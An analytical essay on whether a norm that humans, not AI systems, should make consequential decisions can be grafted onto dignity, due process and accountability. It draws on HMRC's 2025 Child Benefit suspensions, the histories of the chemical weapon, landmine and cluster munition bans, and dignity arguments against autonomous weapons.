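# Grafting a norm of human authority over AI onto dignity, due process and accountability

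## What a human-authority norm is and what grafting means

A human-authority norm is a shared standard that humans, rather than AI systems, should make consequential decisions. Governments have endorsed versions of it, campaigners have pressed for it in weapons negotiations, and lawyers disagree about whether it makes sense. People do not yet take it for granted the way they do the immunity of army doctors in war. Scholars of international politics theorize that a new norm is more likely to reach that point if its advocates attach it to a norm people already hold, which they call grafting. For AI, the existing norms usually proposed are human dignity, due process and accountability, but it is not obvious that any of them will support the new one.

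In 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, looked for claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. The Home Office compared claimants' records with airline data and gave HMRC the names of people who appeared to have left. Between August and October HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records that HMRC suspended each payment as soon as it opened the enquiry, and sent a letter at the same time asking for proof of residence. For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, the letter ran to 14 pages and had over 70 questions. The airline data showed who had meant to travel, not who had gone. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland and over the land border appeared to have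 emigrated. In September 2026 Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that some 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases involved eligible families.

Computers matched the records, but HMRC staff ran the enquiries and decided them. Suppose instead that an AI system had done the whole job, from the match to the suspension. People would object that the system treats a mother as an object, a row of travel data to sort. They would also object that it takes her money before anybody has heard her, and that nobody answers for the decision when it turns out to be wrong.

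HMRC deserved at least the second and third complaints even though humans were in charge. Its internal auditors found that the exercise had no Senior Responsible Owner, the civil service's term for the one official who answers for a project. Staff at a workshop had agreed to drop an early check of payroll records, which would have shown that many of these claimants were working in Britain. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their case before it suspended anything. That deals with much of the complaint about hearings, and would do so about as well if a machine did the suspending. Anyone who wants to base a rule about human deciders on these three objections has to show that they are about machines and not just bad administration.

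### Norms and how they spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", the definition most scholars in the field use. The actors might be states, soldiers, doctors or ministers. A norm differs from a habit because it prescribes what actors ought to do. Breaking a norm draws disapproval, and people who break one tend to feel that they owe an explanation, which leaves a record researchers can study. Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on distinguishing the norm from the behaviour it is supposed to produce. A government can, for example, sincerely endorse human decision-making and then not practise it.

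The human-authority norm comes in several strengths. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a rule that excludes machines from certain kinds of decision. Under the first, the machine still decides, and a human steps in only if someone complains. Only the third is the human-authority norm in full. The same paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision in some form. A promise of review commits a government to much less than a promise to keep the machine out, and a count of endorsements can easily lump the two together. It is also hard to say what counts as a human decision. An HMRC caseworker who opens an enquiry because a data match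 returned a name makes a decision, but perhaps contributes little to it.

New norms need people to promote them, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Their standard example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and promoted the treaty that made medical staff and the wounded neutral in war. Organisations can also be norm entrepreneurs, and the ICRC is now one of the main ones promoting human control over weapons.

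Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. It reaches a tipping point once enough states have adopted it, roughly a third at minimum, though it also matters which states they are. In the second stage, the cascade, other states follow to conform, to gain legitimacy or to be well thought of. In the third, internalisation, nobody argues about the norm any more. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over the first twenty states, and then about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the tipping point. The human-authority norm, in its full form, appears to be in the first stage, though counting weaker endorsements would put it further along.

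Grafting belongs mainly to that first stage. The political scientist Richard Price gave this name to the process of attaching a new norm to an established one, partly by deliberate persuasion and partly through precedent that advocates inherit. A new norm has to compete with older ones, and it is more persuasive, particularly in law, if it fits them. The fit is rarely obvious, so advocates have to construct it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of campaigners who made little headway against "female circumcision", a name that associated the practice with male circumcision, which most people accepted. The name "female genital mutilation" associated it with violence against women instead. Although campaigners can choose their words, they cannot invent the older rule or decide what it has meant so far. Opponents of chemical weapons and landmines worked with inherited precedent of this kind.

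Lawyers are already trying the same thing with AI, though they may not call it grafting. CCR Voices quotes the international lawyer Yuval Shany, who argues that the reasons people give for a right to a human decision resemble the reasons behind existing rights that protect due process, political participation, equality and dignity. Shany concludes that the new right could fit well with the existing ones. This is a fairly explicit proposal for a graft, but it names four possible bases for the new right and leaves open which would work.

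### The three established norms

Human dignity is a status every person has, which means that nobody may treat them as a mere object. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights puts dignity in its first article, and no state voted against the Declaration in 1948. Germany's Basic Law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both open with it. The rule against treating people as objects comes from Immanuel Kant, and opponents of autonomous weapons rely on it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) describes the argument that a machine programmed to kill people treats them as things. Hardly any government rejects dignity, which makes it an attractive basis for a norm of human authority over AI. But governments agree partly because the founding texts specify so little, and a government can accept the word without accepting anything in particular about machines.

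Due process is the legal duty to follow a fair procedure before taking something important from a person. It includes the right to be heard, which lets people put their case before the decision is made. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution guarantee due process. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, guarantees a fair hearing in court, and the EU Charter requires the EU's own institutions to hear a person before taking a measure against them. Common-law courts enforced the idea long before it appeared in a treaty.

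The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already links the right to be heard to human involvement. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a machine takes alone. As reproduced in Privacy Law Bulletin (2021), the article gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision when it rests on a contract or on consent. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, which is the likelier situation for a benefits office, the article requires only that the statute contain suitable safeguards.

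Accountability is the duty of an identifiable actor to explain a decision to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. It has no single founding document, but the UN Convention against Corruption commits nearly every state to promoting it, and many audit laws and codes of conduct apply it. HMRC had plenty of people to explain itself to, but it had lacked an identifiable actor inside the department. The Treasury Committee called its approach cavalier in November 2025, and the Public Accounts Committee recalled that criticism when it announced its own hearings.

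In parliamentary systems on the British model, accountability takes the form of ministerial responsibility, the convention that a minister answers to parliament for what the department does, including things the minister never saw. It is mostly custom, though Britain's Ministerial Code sets it down. In August 2026, for example, New Zealand's social development ministry admitted that it had wrongly suspended some people's payments, two days after its minister had told Parliament that no such thing had happened, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). A new law required yearly reviews, and staff could not keep up with the paperwork. Automated decisions were expected in parts of those reviews, according to the notes to the bill, but the failure here was a human backlog. The minister had to answer for it either way. It is unclear whether that helps the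 human-authority norm, since a minister who can answer for an overworked office can presumably answer for a computer too.

### Three classes of decision

We need to separate consequential decisions into three classes, because the category is too broad to argue about as a whole and the established norms do not all apply to the same decisions.

Some decisions concern an identified person, such as when a benefits office stops a payment, a bank refuses a loan, or a judge passes sentence. In each case, the decider has a file on that person and can write to them.

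Decisions to use force are different, even when the target is a person. Under the definition the ICRC (2026) uses, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention after it is activated. It works from a general profile of a target, so the user does not know in advance whom it will strike, or exactly when or where. Nobody can therefore notify the target beforehand, and a person who has been killed cannot appeal.

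Other decisions are collective, such as budgets, policy and legislation. They affect everybody or whole groups, and name no one. In the HMRC case, the workshop that dropped the payroll check made a collective decision. It didn't rule on any family's claim, but it probably did more harm than any single caseworker. Collective decisions get much less attention in writing about a right to a human decision than loans, court rulings and weapons do. They may matter most if AI systems take on more of the work of government, but they are also where it is hardest to say whose dignity or whose hearing is at stake.

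### Objections that depend on the machine's faults

Objections to machine decisions can also be contingent, meaning they would disappear if the machine became good enough, or non-contingent, meaning they hold however well it performs. The debate on autonomous weapons has made this distinction most clearly. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) separates ethical objections that rest on the limits of technology from those that don't depend on what the technology can do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) calls the first kind "contingent".

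One contingent objection is that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. It is a good legal argument because the laws of war already require armies to make that distinction. But Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that once people believe a weapon can make the distinction, the argument becomes a reason to accept the weapon.

Peter Asaro defends a non-contingent norm of human authority. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, quotes his view that a human must review any automated process, "however good it might be", before it uses lethal force. Asaro thinks present systems have plenty of shortcomings, but he regards human review as a moral duty that would hold even if a machine measurably outperformed soldiers.

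Objections of the second kind are harder for advocates to defend. Someone who objects that a machine makes too many mistakes can point to the mistakes, but someone who says that it must not decide even when it makes fewer has to explain what is wrong with the better result. Lim thinks the attempts to explain this by appeal to dignity fail. It can also be hard to tell which kind an objection is. Lim suspects that the worry that nobody answers for a machine's decision, which sounds permanent, is also contingent, because people already tolerate gaps in responsibility for other technologies once the risk is low enough.

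Arguing for human authority on the grounds that AI makes mistakes looks weaker every year. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reported that AI tools often make fewer errors overall than most human deciders, except in one-off circumstances and fundamental value choices. Collective decisions involve many such value choices, and nobody can settle those by counting errors.

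### What to ask of each norm

All of this comes down to three questions for dignity, due process and accountability alike:

1. Does the norm require a human decider?
2. Which decisions does it reach?
3. Does it still hold as machines improve?

The answer to the opening question can be "no" even for an important norm. Due process, for example, might require a fair hearing without requiring that a human conduct it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right has failed to serve any of the purposes behind it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He would rather the law protect human agency by other means than rely on a human in the loop.

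The reach of the old norm matters because a new norm grafted onto it applies only where the old one does. A rule about hearings, for example, could protect every benefits claimant in Europe and still not cover a budget that an AI system drafted.

Improvements in AI could do more than weaken a norm. People value hearings partly because they get the facts right, and accountability partly because it discourages carelessness. If a machine comes to do those jobs better than an official, the same norm becomes a reason to use the machine instead.

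## How earlier weapons bans were attached to older rules

The evidence that grafting works comes from a fairly small set of campaigns, most of them against weapons. Political scientists have studied treaties, speeches and conference records to trace how advocates used an older rule to win support for a new one. These histories explain well how grafting can persuade people, but they are weaker evidence that grafting caused a norm to succeed, and weaker still that it made the norm succeed sooner.

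### Chemical weapons and the ban on poison

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 banned poison and poisoned weapons in its rules for war on land, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* recounts. A separate declaration outlawed projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases. The ban on poison codified an old taboo, but the declaration was new and covered a weapon that no army had yet. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, thinks it passed largely for that reason, because delegates wanted a grand conference to produce a result and could easily give up a shell nobody had built.

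The 1899 declaration didn't prevent the use of gas in the First World War. In 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and both sides used gas until the end of the war. But the declaration gave later diplomats something to reaffirm, and Price and Tannenwald trace how they did so in *Norms and Deterrence*. The Treaty of Versailles forbade gas to Germany and cited the earlier prohibition as its basis. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosive, banning its use against cities but allowing it against troops. But the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use. The other delegates accepted the ban because they thought it repeated what governments had already agreed, and because they doubted that it would matter much. The Washington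 treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which anchored the norm for most of the century. Price and Tannenwald think governments would probably not have agreed to the interwar bans without the 1899 declaration.

Luck also played a large part in the ban on gas. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments, especially in Britain and the United States, wildly exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, because the industry wanted tariffs and the departments wanted to survive. Hardly anyone contradicted them, since opponents of gas were making equally frightening predictions for their own reasons. The resulting scare put a ban back on the agenda, the opposite of what the lobbyists wanted. Then, in the Second World War, Hitler did not use gas against Allied armies or cities. Price attributes this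 largely to fear of retaliation, but the reasons soon stopped mattering. When US senators debated Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, some said it must be particularly bad because even Hitler hadn't used it.

The old ban on poison had a supporting role in the ban on chemical weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink report Price's argument that the association with poison was important for sustaining the prohibition, which is a more modest claim than that it created the prohibition. Scholars disagree about where the poison taboo came from. According to *Poison weapons taboo*, Michael Mandelbaum suggests that humans inherit an aversion to toxic substances, while Price thinks that rulers wanted to exclude a weapon they could not defend themselves against. If Mandelbaum is right, the case is weak evidence for grafting, because people would have recoiled from gas with or without an older rule. Soldiers' accounts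 count against his view. Many soldiers grudgingly came to accept gas as one more horror of modern war, and those in *All Quiet on the Western Front* find tanks worse.

Repeating the success of earlier bans will be harder with AI, because governments renounced gas shells before they had any, whereas tax offices, banks and armies already use automated systems. A government that promises human authority over those systems' decisions now has something to give up. The promise is probably still easier to make for collective decisions such as budgets and legislation, which few governments have formally handed over to automated systems.

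### Landmines and cluster munitions

Price's 1998 study of the campaign against anti-personnel landmines describes four techniques. Campaigners made mines a public issue by gathering and publishing information about the people the mines maimed. They built networks of aid workers, doctors, deminers and sympathetic officials across many countries. They grafted the ban onto rules that governments already accepted. They also kept demanding that governments explain in public why they still needed the weapon.

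The ban on landmines built on two older norms. The laws of war already obliged armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a buried mine can't do that because it goes off under whoever steps on it, often years after the war has ended. The taboo on chemical weapons showed that governments could outlaw a whole class of weapon instead of regulating how soldiers used it.

Regulation had a poor record by then. A 1980 protocol allowed mines but restricted where and how armies could lay them, and civilians went on losing limbs in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. In 1996 governments revised the protocol to require that mines be detectable and that some kinds self-destruct after a time, but they still allowed the weapon. Campaigners took this as proof that only a ban would work.

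Support then grew quickly. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, about a third of all states and roughly the tipping point. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting the ban in mid-1997. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States had initially supported a ban but refused to join.

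Cluster munitions came next, and the argument against them was mostly an analogy with landmines. These weapons scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode on landing and lie in the fields until a farmer or a child disturbs them, much as mines do. Norway started separate negotiations in 2007, as Canada had for landmines, and more than ninety states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008.

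That convention's definition of cluster munitions excludes a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. Campaigners had objected to cluster munitions because they kill indiscriminately, both when they land and afterwards. The negotiators therefore exempted weapons designed to avoid both problems, and wrote the technical standard for meeting the objection into the treaty. A human-authority norm grafted onto the protection of civilians would probably acquire a similar exception for systems that distinguish well between civilians and combatants, which helps to explain why Rosert and Sauer would rather build on dignity.

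### How a graft persuades people

An older rule can help a newer one in several ways, and they don't all work on the same audience.

Analogy persuades nearly everyone. People who already condemn one practice extend that judgment to another when they notice it shares the objectionable feature. The renaming of "female circumcision" as "female genital mutilation" relied on this. In Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's account, which Finnemore and Sikkink retell, the new name also put the practice under well-established human rights norms, which made it harder to dismiss as someone else's custom.

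Legal precedent influences diplomats, judges and their advisers because they need an earlier rule to cite. A delegate at Washington could tell himself that governments had settled in 1899 whether gas was worse than shrapnel, so he did not have to decide. Each ban made the next one look like a smaller step. The earlier rules did not have to work. The Hague declaration and the Washington treaty both served as precedents, although armies had broken the first and the second never took effect.

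Once a norm against a weapon has some support, the burden of proof can shift from the campaigners who want it banned to anyone who uses it. Price and Tannenwald's history of gas shows this shift over about seventy years. In the First World War the Germans argued openly that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with artillery. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that the ban would oblige American troops to shell and bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour with gas. Iraq, by contrast, did not admit to using gas against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s. Even then its leaders never argued that gas was humane, and said instead that they supported the general rule and were only defending their territory.

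The equivalent for AI would be a rule that an agency must justify removing the human from a decision, whereas at present the person affected often has to justify wanting a human involved.

Campaigners can also hold governments to what they have said. Finnemore and Sikkink describe much of this work as pointing out the gap between what leaders say and what they do, and holding them personally responsible for the results, which is uncomfortable for leaders who care what others think of them. The United States, for example, kept explaining why it needed mines in South Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat these explanations as evidence that the norm already had some influence on the US government. The technique needs a fairly definite promise, because a government that has only promised to respect human dignity can usually say that it does.

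### Campaigns that failed anyway

Temperance is an awkward case for the theory. Many of the people who fought slavery and demanded votes for women also campaigned against alcohol. They brought the same skills, and their constant talk of the wives and children of drunken men plausibly linked the cause to an older norm of protecting the vulnerable. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the campaign never reached a tipping point. They draw their explanation from Keck and Sikkink, who argue that norms spread best when they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short. They suggest this could also be why norms against drinking and smoking suddenly grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke. On this view, temperance campaigners had an older norm to appeal to but could not connect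 drinking to it clearly enough.

A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed as well. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread*, draws on Keck and Sikkink to explain that the campaign clashed with Kenyan nationalists, who regarded the practice as part of their culture and identity. The campaign against foot-binding in China had succeeded a few decades earlier. Chinese reformers already wanted to raise the status of women as part of strengthening the nation, and the campaign added moral force to their efforts. Both practices injured girls, so the injury can't explain why only one campaign succeeded, but influential local people wanted the change in China and opposed it in Kenya.

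### Local actors and what they keep

Acharya builds a rival theory on this difference. In his view, scholars of grafting concentrate on outsiders who repackage a norm for foreign audiences, and say little about how the older norm changes the new one. He proposes localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits what they already believe. He drew the model from the early history of Southeast Asia, where rulers borrowed the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it raised their standing, but still believed in the ruler's innate spiritual energy. Thai shrines placed Buddhist deities alongside local spirits.

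Acharya describes localisation as starting with resistance to a foreign norm. Some local people then come to think the norm could strengthen an institution they value, and they present it to their compatriots that way. They keep the parts that fit and discard the rest, which he calls pruning. If this goes well, the local institution gains prestige. It helps a great deal if nobody can dismiss the advocates as foreign stooges. Soviet supporters of a strictly defensive military posture, for example, found a defensive tradition in Soviet history so the idea would not look like a Western import.

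Grafting is one step in the process Acharya describes, so the two theories are compatible, but they give different advice. Someone who thinks grafting is the whole process will look for the most prestigious universal norm, probably dignity. Acharya's theory suggests finding what each country's own officials and lawyers already care about and letting them attach the new norm to it.

Acharya tests the theory on two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first, for "cooperative security", adapted a European idea about building security together with rivals. ASEAN accepted it, set up formal security dialogues and took a central role in a new security institution for the wider region. The second, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the rule that members stay out of each other's internal affairs, and it produced only weak policy instruments.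 Acharya argues that local advocates could fit the first proposal to ASEAN's existing norms and use it to make the organisation more important, but could do neither with the second, which went against the norm that members cared about most.

The responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocities, had a similar reception in the region. Its advocates deliberately attached it to sovereignty by describing sovereignty as a responsibility. Some Southeast Asian governments adopted the phrase, but Capie finds few signs that local actors drove the norm's reception and concludes that it had not been localised.

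Borrowers can also use a norm more for their own ends than for its intended purpose. Ruland finds in *Constructing Regionalism Domestically* that Indonesia's foreign policy elite championed European ideas of regional integration after the financial crisis of 1997–98, but skilfully blended them with older local views. The European ideas made a long-standing ambition to lead the region look modern.

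A government can easily drop parts of a human-authority norm. One that finds the norm appealing but also wants to automate its benefits office could keep only the right to a review after the decision, and sincerely report that it had adopted the norm.

### Whether grafted norms spread faster

If grafting speeds up a norm's spread, norms grafted onto older ones should on average spread faster than comparable norms that weren't. To test this, a researcher would have to list proposed norms, including those that failed, and use what campaigners wrote before the outcome was known to identify which were grafted. Neither Finnemore and Sikkink, nor Price and Tannenwald, nor Acharya makes this comparison.

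Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms in general now spread faster, partly because international organisations give campaigners more places to negotiate. They point to the norm on violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years, far faster than women's suffrage. If they are right, a recent grafted norm will look fast next to an old ungrafted one even if the graft contributed nothing.

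The weapons bans didn't develop at a consistent speed either, though the landmine and gas bans were both grafted onto older rules. The landmine campaign formed in 1992 and had its treaty five years later. The gas norm took 26 years to get from the Hague declaration to the Geneva Protocol, and 94 years to get from the declaration to the convention that banned possession.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because researchers mostly study bans that happened, and almost any successful ban can be traced back to some older rule. Acharya complains that scholars of norms have sought out dramatic moral change and neglected "the dog who didn't bark". His own comparison of two ASEAN proposals is better in this respect because one of them failed. But he already knew which one ASEAN had accepted when he judged how well each fitted local norms, and a good fit is easy to see in hindsight.

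The norm against using nuclear weapons had no chain of treaties behind it like the one for gas. Price and Tannenwald write that in 1945 the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued the firebombing of Japanese cities, and most Americans approved. The stigma came later, but they judge it to be probably stronger and more universal than the stigma on gas. The nuclear norm did also grow from an older one, since thermonuclear weapons conflicted with existing ideas of proportion in war. But the laws of war contain so many principles that a researcher can find an older basis for practically any norm about weapons, and if every norm has one, grafting can't explain why some do better than others.

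Price and Tannenwald have a good answer, in the case of gas, to sceptics who explain weapons bans by saying that armies give up what they don't much want. Military experts disagreed about the usefulness of gas for decades, and some were enthusiastic. During the Second World War an American general, Alden Waitt, called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses" on the Pacific islands. The United States still did not use it there, even though, in Price and Tannenwald's view, there was no threat of Japanese retaliation. They concede that armies were generally unprepared for gas warfare by then, but argue that the norm against gas was partly responsible, because law and public disgust had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

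The answer is less convincing for landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, moved to leave it because they thought they might need mines. For these governments, the norm seems to have held while they could do without the weapon. AI decision-making is much harder to renounce than landmines because it is cheap, useful to nearly every department of government, and still improving. A graft may well achieve less against it than the record of weapons bans suggests.

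The successful cases were also alike in the kind of harm they addressed. Mines, cluster bomblets and genital mutilation all injure people who have done nothing to deserve it, and campaigners could show photographs of the injuries. Keck and Sikkink would expect norms against such harm to spread for that reason alone. Autonomous weapons are similar enough for the precedent to be of some use in the UN talks about them. A stopped benefit payment or an AI-drafted budget can do a great deal of harm, but through a long chain of causes, and the harm is hard to show in a photograph.

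### Inherited limits and rival grafts

A norm built on an older rule also takes on that rule's gaps. The Hague declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying once a non-party joined the war. The parties were the states that regarded themselves as civilised, and the norm kept its link to civilisation long after the wording had gone. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, it argued that the Ethiopians had shown themselves unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas by telling Europeans that they lived on "a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald see a connection between the two cases. The association with civilised conduct made it harder for industrial powers to use gas on each other, and easier to excuse its use elsewhere.

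Other gaps were technical. The declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany released gas from cylinders. The Geneva Protocol forbade the use of chemical weapons but allowed states to go on developing and producing them (Maskell, 2026, *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*). Drafters took years to find wording without such gaps. Their solution was the general purpose criterion, which bans toxic chemicals by their intended use rather than by a list. The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, traces the criterion to a draft treaty of the early 1930s, but it did not become binding law for chemical weapons until the convention of 1993. A rule about AI that applies only to fully automated decisions has a similar gap, since an agency can avoid it by having an official approve whatever the system recommends.

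Opponents of a norm can also graft their position onto an older rule, sometimes the same one its advocates use. The gas lobby of the 1920s argued that gas fit the humanitarian tradition in the laws of war. The American Legion, which represented US veterans, declared in 1926 that gas was "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been gassed in the First World War, recommended it on similar grounds. Anyone who thought the laws of war were meant to reduce suffering had to take this argument seriously. The advocates of a ban eventually won, but the older norm did not guarantee that they would.

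Western states had grouped chemical weapons with nuclear weapons as "weapons of mass destruction" to stop both from spreading. Several Arab governments accepted the category and used it to ask why Israel could keep a nuclear arsenal while its neighbours had to give up chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald argue that this challenge reinforced the taboo on using chemical weapons, because it only made sense if such weapons were terrible.

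People who want AI systems to make decisions can also appeal to good older norms. They can argue that a machine treats like cases alike, as equality before the law requires, or that it answers a claimant in a minute when an office takes months. They can defend a more accurate weapon as a way to protect civilians. Most of these arguments get stronger as the systems improve, so an advocate of human authority needs an older norm that the other side can't use equally well.

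## The argument from human dignity

Dignity looks like the best candidate for a norm that the other side can't use equally well. Someone who wants a more accurate machine to decide can promise fewer dead civilians or fewer wrong refusals, but that doesn't obviously answer a person who objects to being handled as an object. Supporters of the dignity argument usually rely on two premises and a conclusion:

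1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. A machine that makes a grave decision about a person reduces them to data it cannot understand, which is a way of treating them as a mere object.
3. Humans must therefore make the grave decisions about persons.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a human decider would treat the person better. Supporters rarely spell out this assumption, and much of the criticism concerns it.

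### From deliberation to dignity

Lawyers and philosophers first developed the argument from human dignity in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns divides that debate into two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The first is whether autonomous weapons can choose targets at least as lawfully as soldiers do, and he expects that they increasingly will. Many people ask only that question. Heyns, who as a UN special rapporteur had asked governments in 2013 to suspend work on these weapons, thinks that even a machine that met this standard should not decide who dies.

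Heyns takes part of his case from Asaro, who finds in the laws of war an implicit requirement that a human deliberate before using lethal force. Asaro holds that humans have no power to kill without applying their minds, and nobody can delegate a power they don't have. Heyns connects this to the right to life, which in international law protects people against "arbitrary" killing. If killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, it violates the rights even of an enemy soldier whom an army could otherwise lawfully kill.

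He argues that the deeper value at stake is dignity. People whom the law allows an army to kill keep their other rights, including the right to be taken seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals. They cannot appeal to a machine's humanity. He admits that most people under fire have no real chance to appeal to a soldier's either, but he thinks the hope of doing so matters. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 could have qualified for a medal by shooting down a damaged Allied bomber. Stigler escorted it to safety instead, whereas a weapon set to fire whenever the law permits would have shot it down.

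The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more cautious in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's idea, which Heyns also uses, that even in war an attack must express some relationship between persons. If the robot itself does the killing, that relationship is missing. But if the robot is only a commander's tool, whether using it is disrespectful depends on convention, much as custom determines what counts as an insult to the dead. Sparrow thinks the conventional version is still enough to justify a ban. This basis is less secure than it first appears, because conventions change and people might get used to autonomous weapons as they got used to bombers. A treaty could help entrench the convention before that happens, though.

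### Why Rosert and Sauer put dignity first

In 2019 Rosert and Sauer observed that the campaign against autonomous weapons still led with the main argument it had inherited from the campaign against landmines, that such weapons violate the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants. They agreed that machines of the time could not tell the two apart, since whether someone is a civilian depends on context that is hard to program. But a weapon with a computer, unlike a landmine, might learn to do so. Opponents of a ban were already making this point, which kept drawing campaigners into arguments about hypothetical technology.

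Rosert and Sauer make two further objections to relying on distinction. It implies that armies may use these weapons on combatants as long as no civilian is harmed, which they reject because combatants have dignity too. It also invites a compromise in which governments allow the weapons wherever civilians are unlikely to be, such as on the high seas or in predefined "kill boxes". The cluster munitions treaty's exemption for precise submunitions suggests that this worry is realistic. Such a compromise would not satisfy the dignity argument, because a sailor whom a machine selects as a target at sea is as much a person as a civilian in a town.

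Rosert and Sauer answer three objections to their proposal, one of which is that it sets up a false choice between law and morality. They reply that the two are closely intertwined, and that campaigners usually bring morality back into the legal debate through the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war that invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Because lawyers dispute the clause's legal effect, Rosert and Sauer would rather appeal to dignity directly. This makes the message simpler but gives up some of the support a graft is supposed to provide. A diplomat who hears only that autonomous weapons are inhumane has nothing to cite as definite as the 1899 declaration that was available to the delegates who banned gas at Washington.

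Another objection is that the victim dies whether a human or a machine does the killing. Rosert and Sauer think the difference matters to the person dying, and quote Asaro's view that without a meaningful decision to use violence the deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary". They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing, because the public may lose touch with humanitarian norms altogether if no soldier has to live with the act. This second reply is better, because it is hard to show that someone hit by a missile is worse off if software chose the target. But it is partly a prediction about societies, which evidence could refute, and it would also count against much remote warfare in which humans make every decision.

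The remaining objection is that governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty about the laws of war in which dignity is not a central concept. Rosert and Sauer concede this, but point out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions were both reached after negotiations moved outside that convention. They expect dignity to persuade more governments in a wider setting such as the General Assembly. They also expect it to move the public, whose dislike of these weapons is mostly visceral, and cite a poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. Such a poll can't show whether dignity is the reason for the opposition.

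Their claim is about which argument should come first. It does not require campaigners to drop the protection of civilians, and they say they favour using every valid argument. Progress in AI since 2019 has probably strengthened their case against relying on distinction. Whether dignity can serve as the main argument instead depends on its premises.

### Whether dignity is too vague

Critics usually object that the rule against treating people as objects settles very little. In *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008), Christopher McCrudden compared how courts use the concept of dignity and found a common core: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the individual, not the other way round. Beyond that core, judges have used dignity to support very different results. French authorities, for example, banned dwarf-throwing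 as an affront to dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by being thrown, argued that the ban violated his dignity because it took away his job.

People could disagree about AI in the same way, with both sides using the word "degrading" correctly. One claimant may find it degrading that a machine rules on her disability benefit, while another may prefer the machine because she finds it degrading to describe her incontinence to an official.

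Rosert and Sauer answer critics on this point, including Deane-Peter Baker, who wrote the Strategy Bridge essay on the "awkwardness" of the dignity objection. They reply that many central concepts in the laws of war, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering, are also vague. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a norm has to be precise. But lawyers have given proportionality some content through tests such as what a reasonable military commander would do. Dignity would need a similar test for machine decisions, and the rulings Heyns cites don't provide one.

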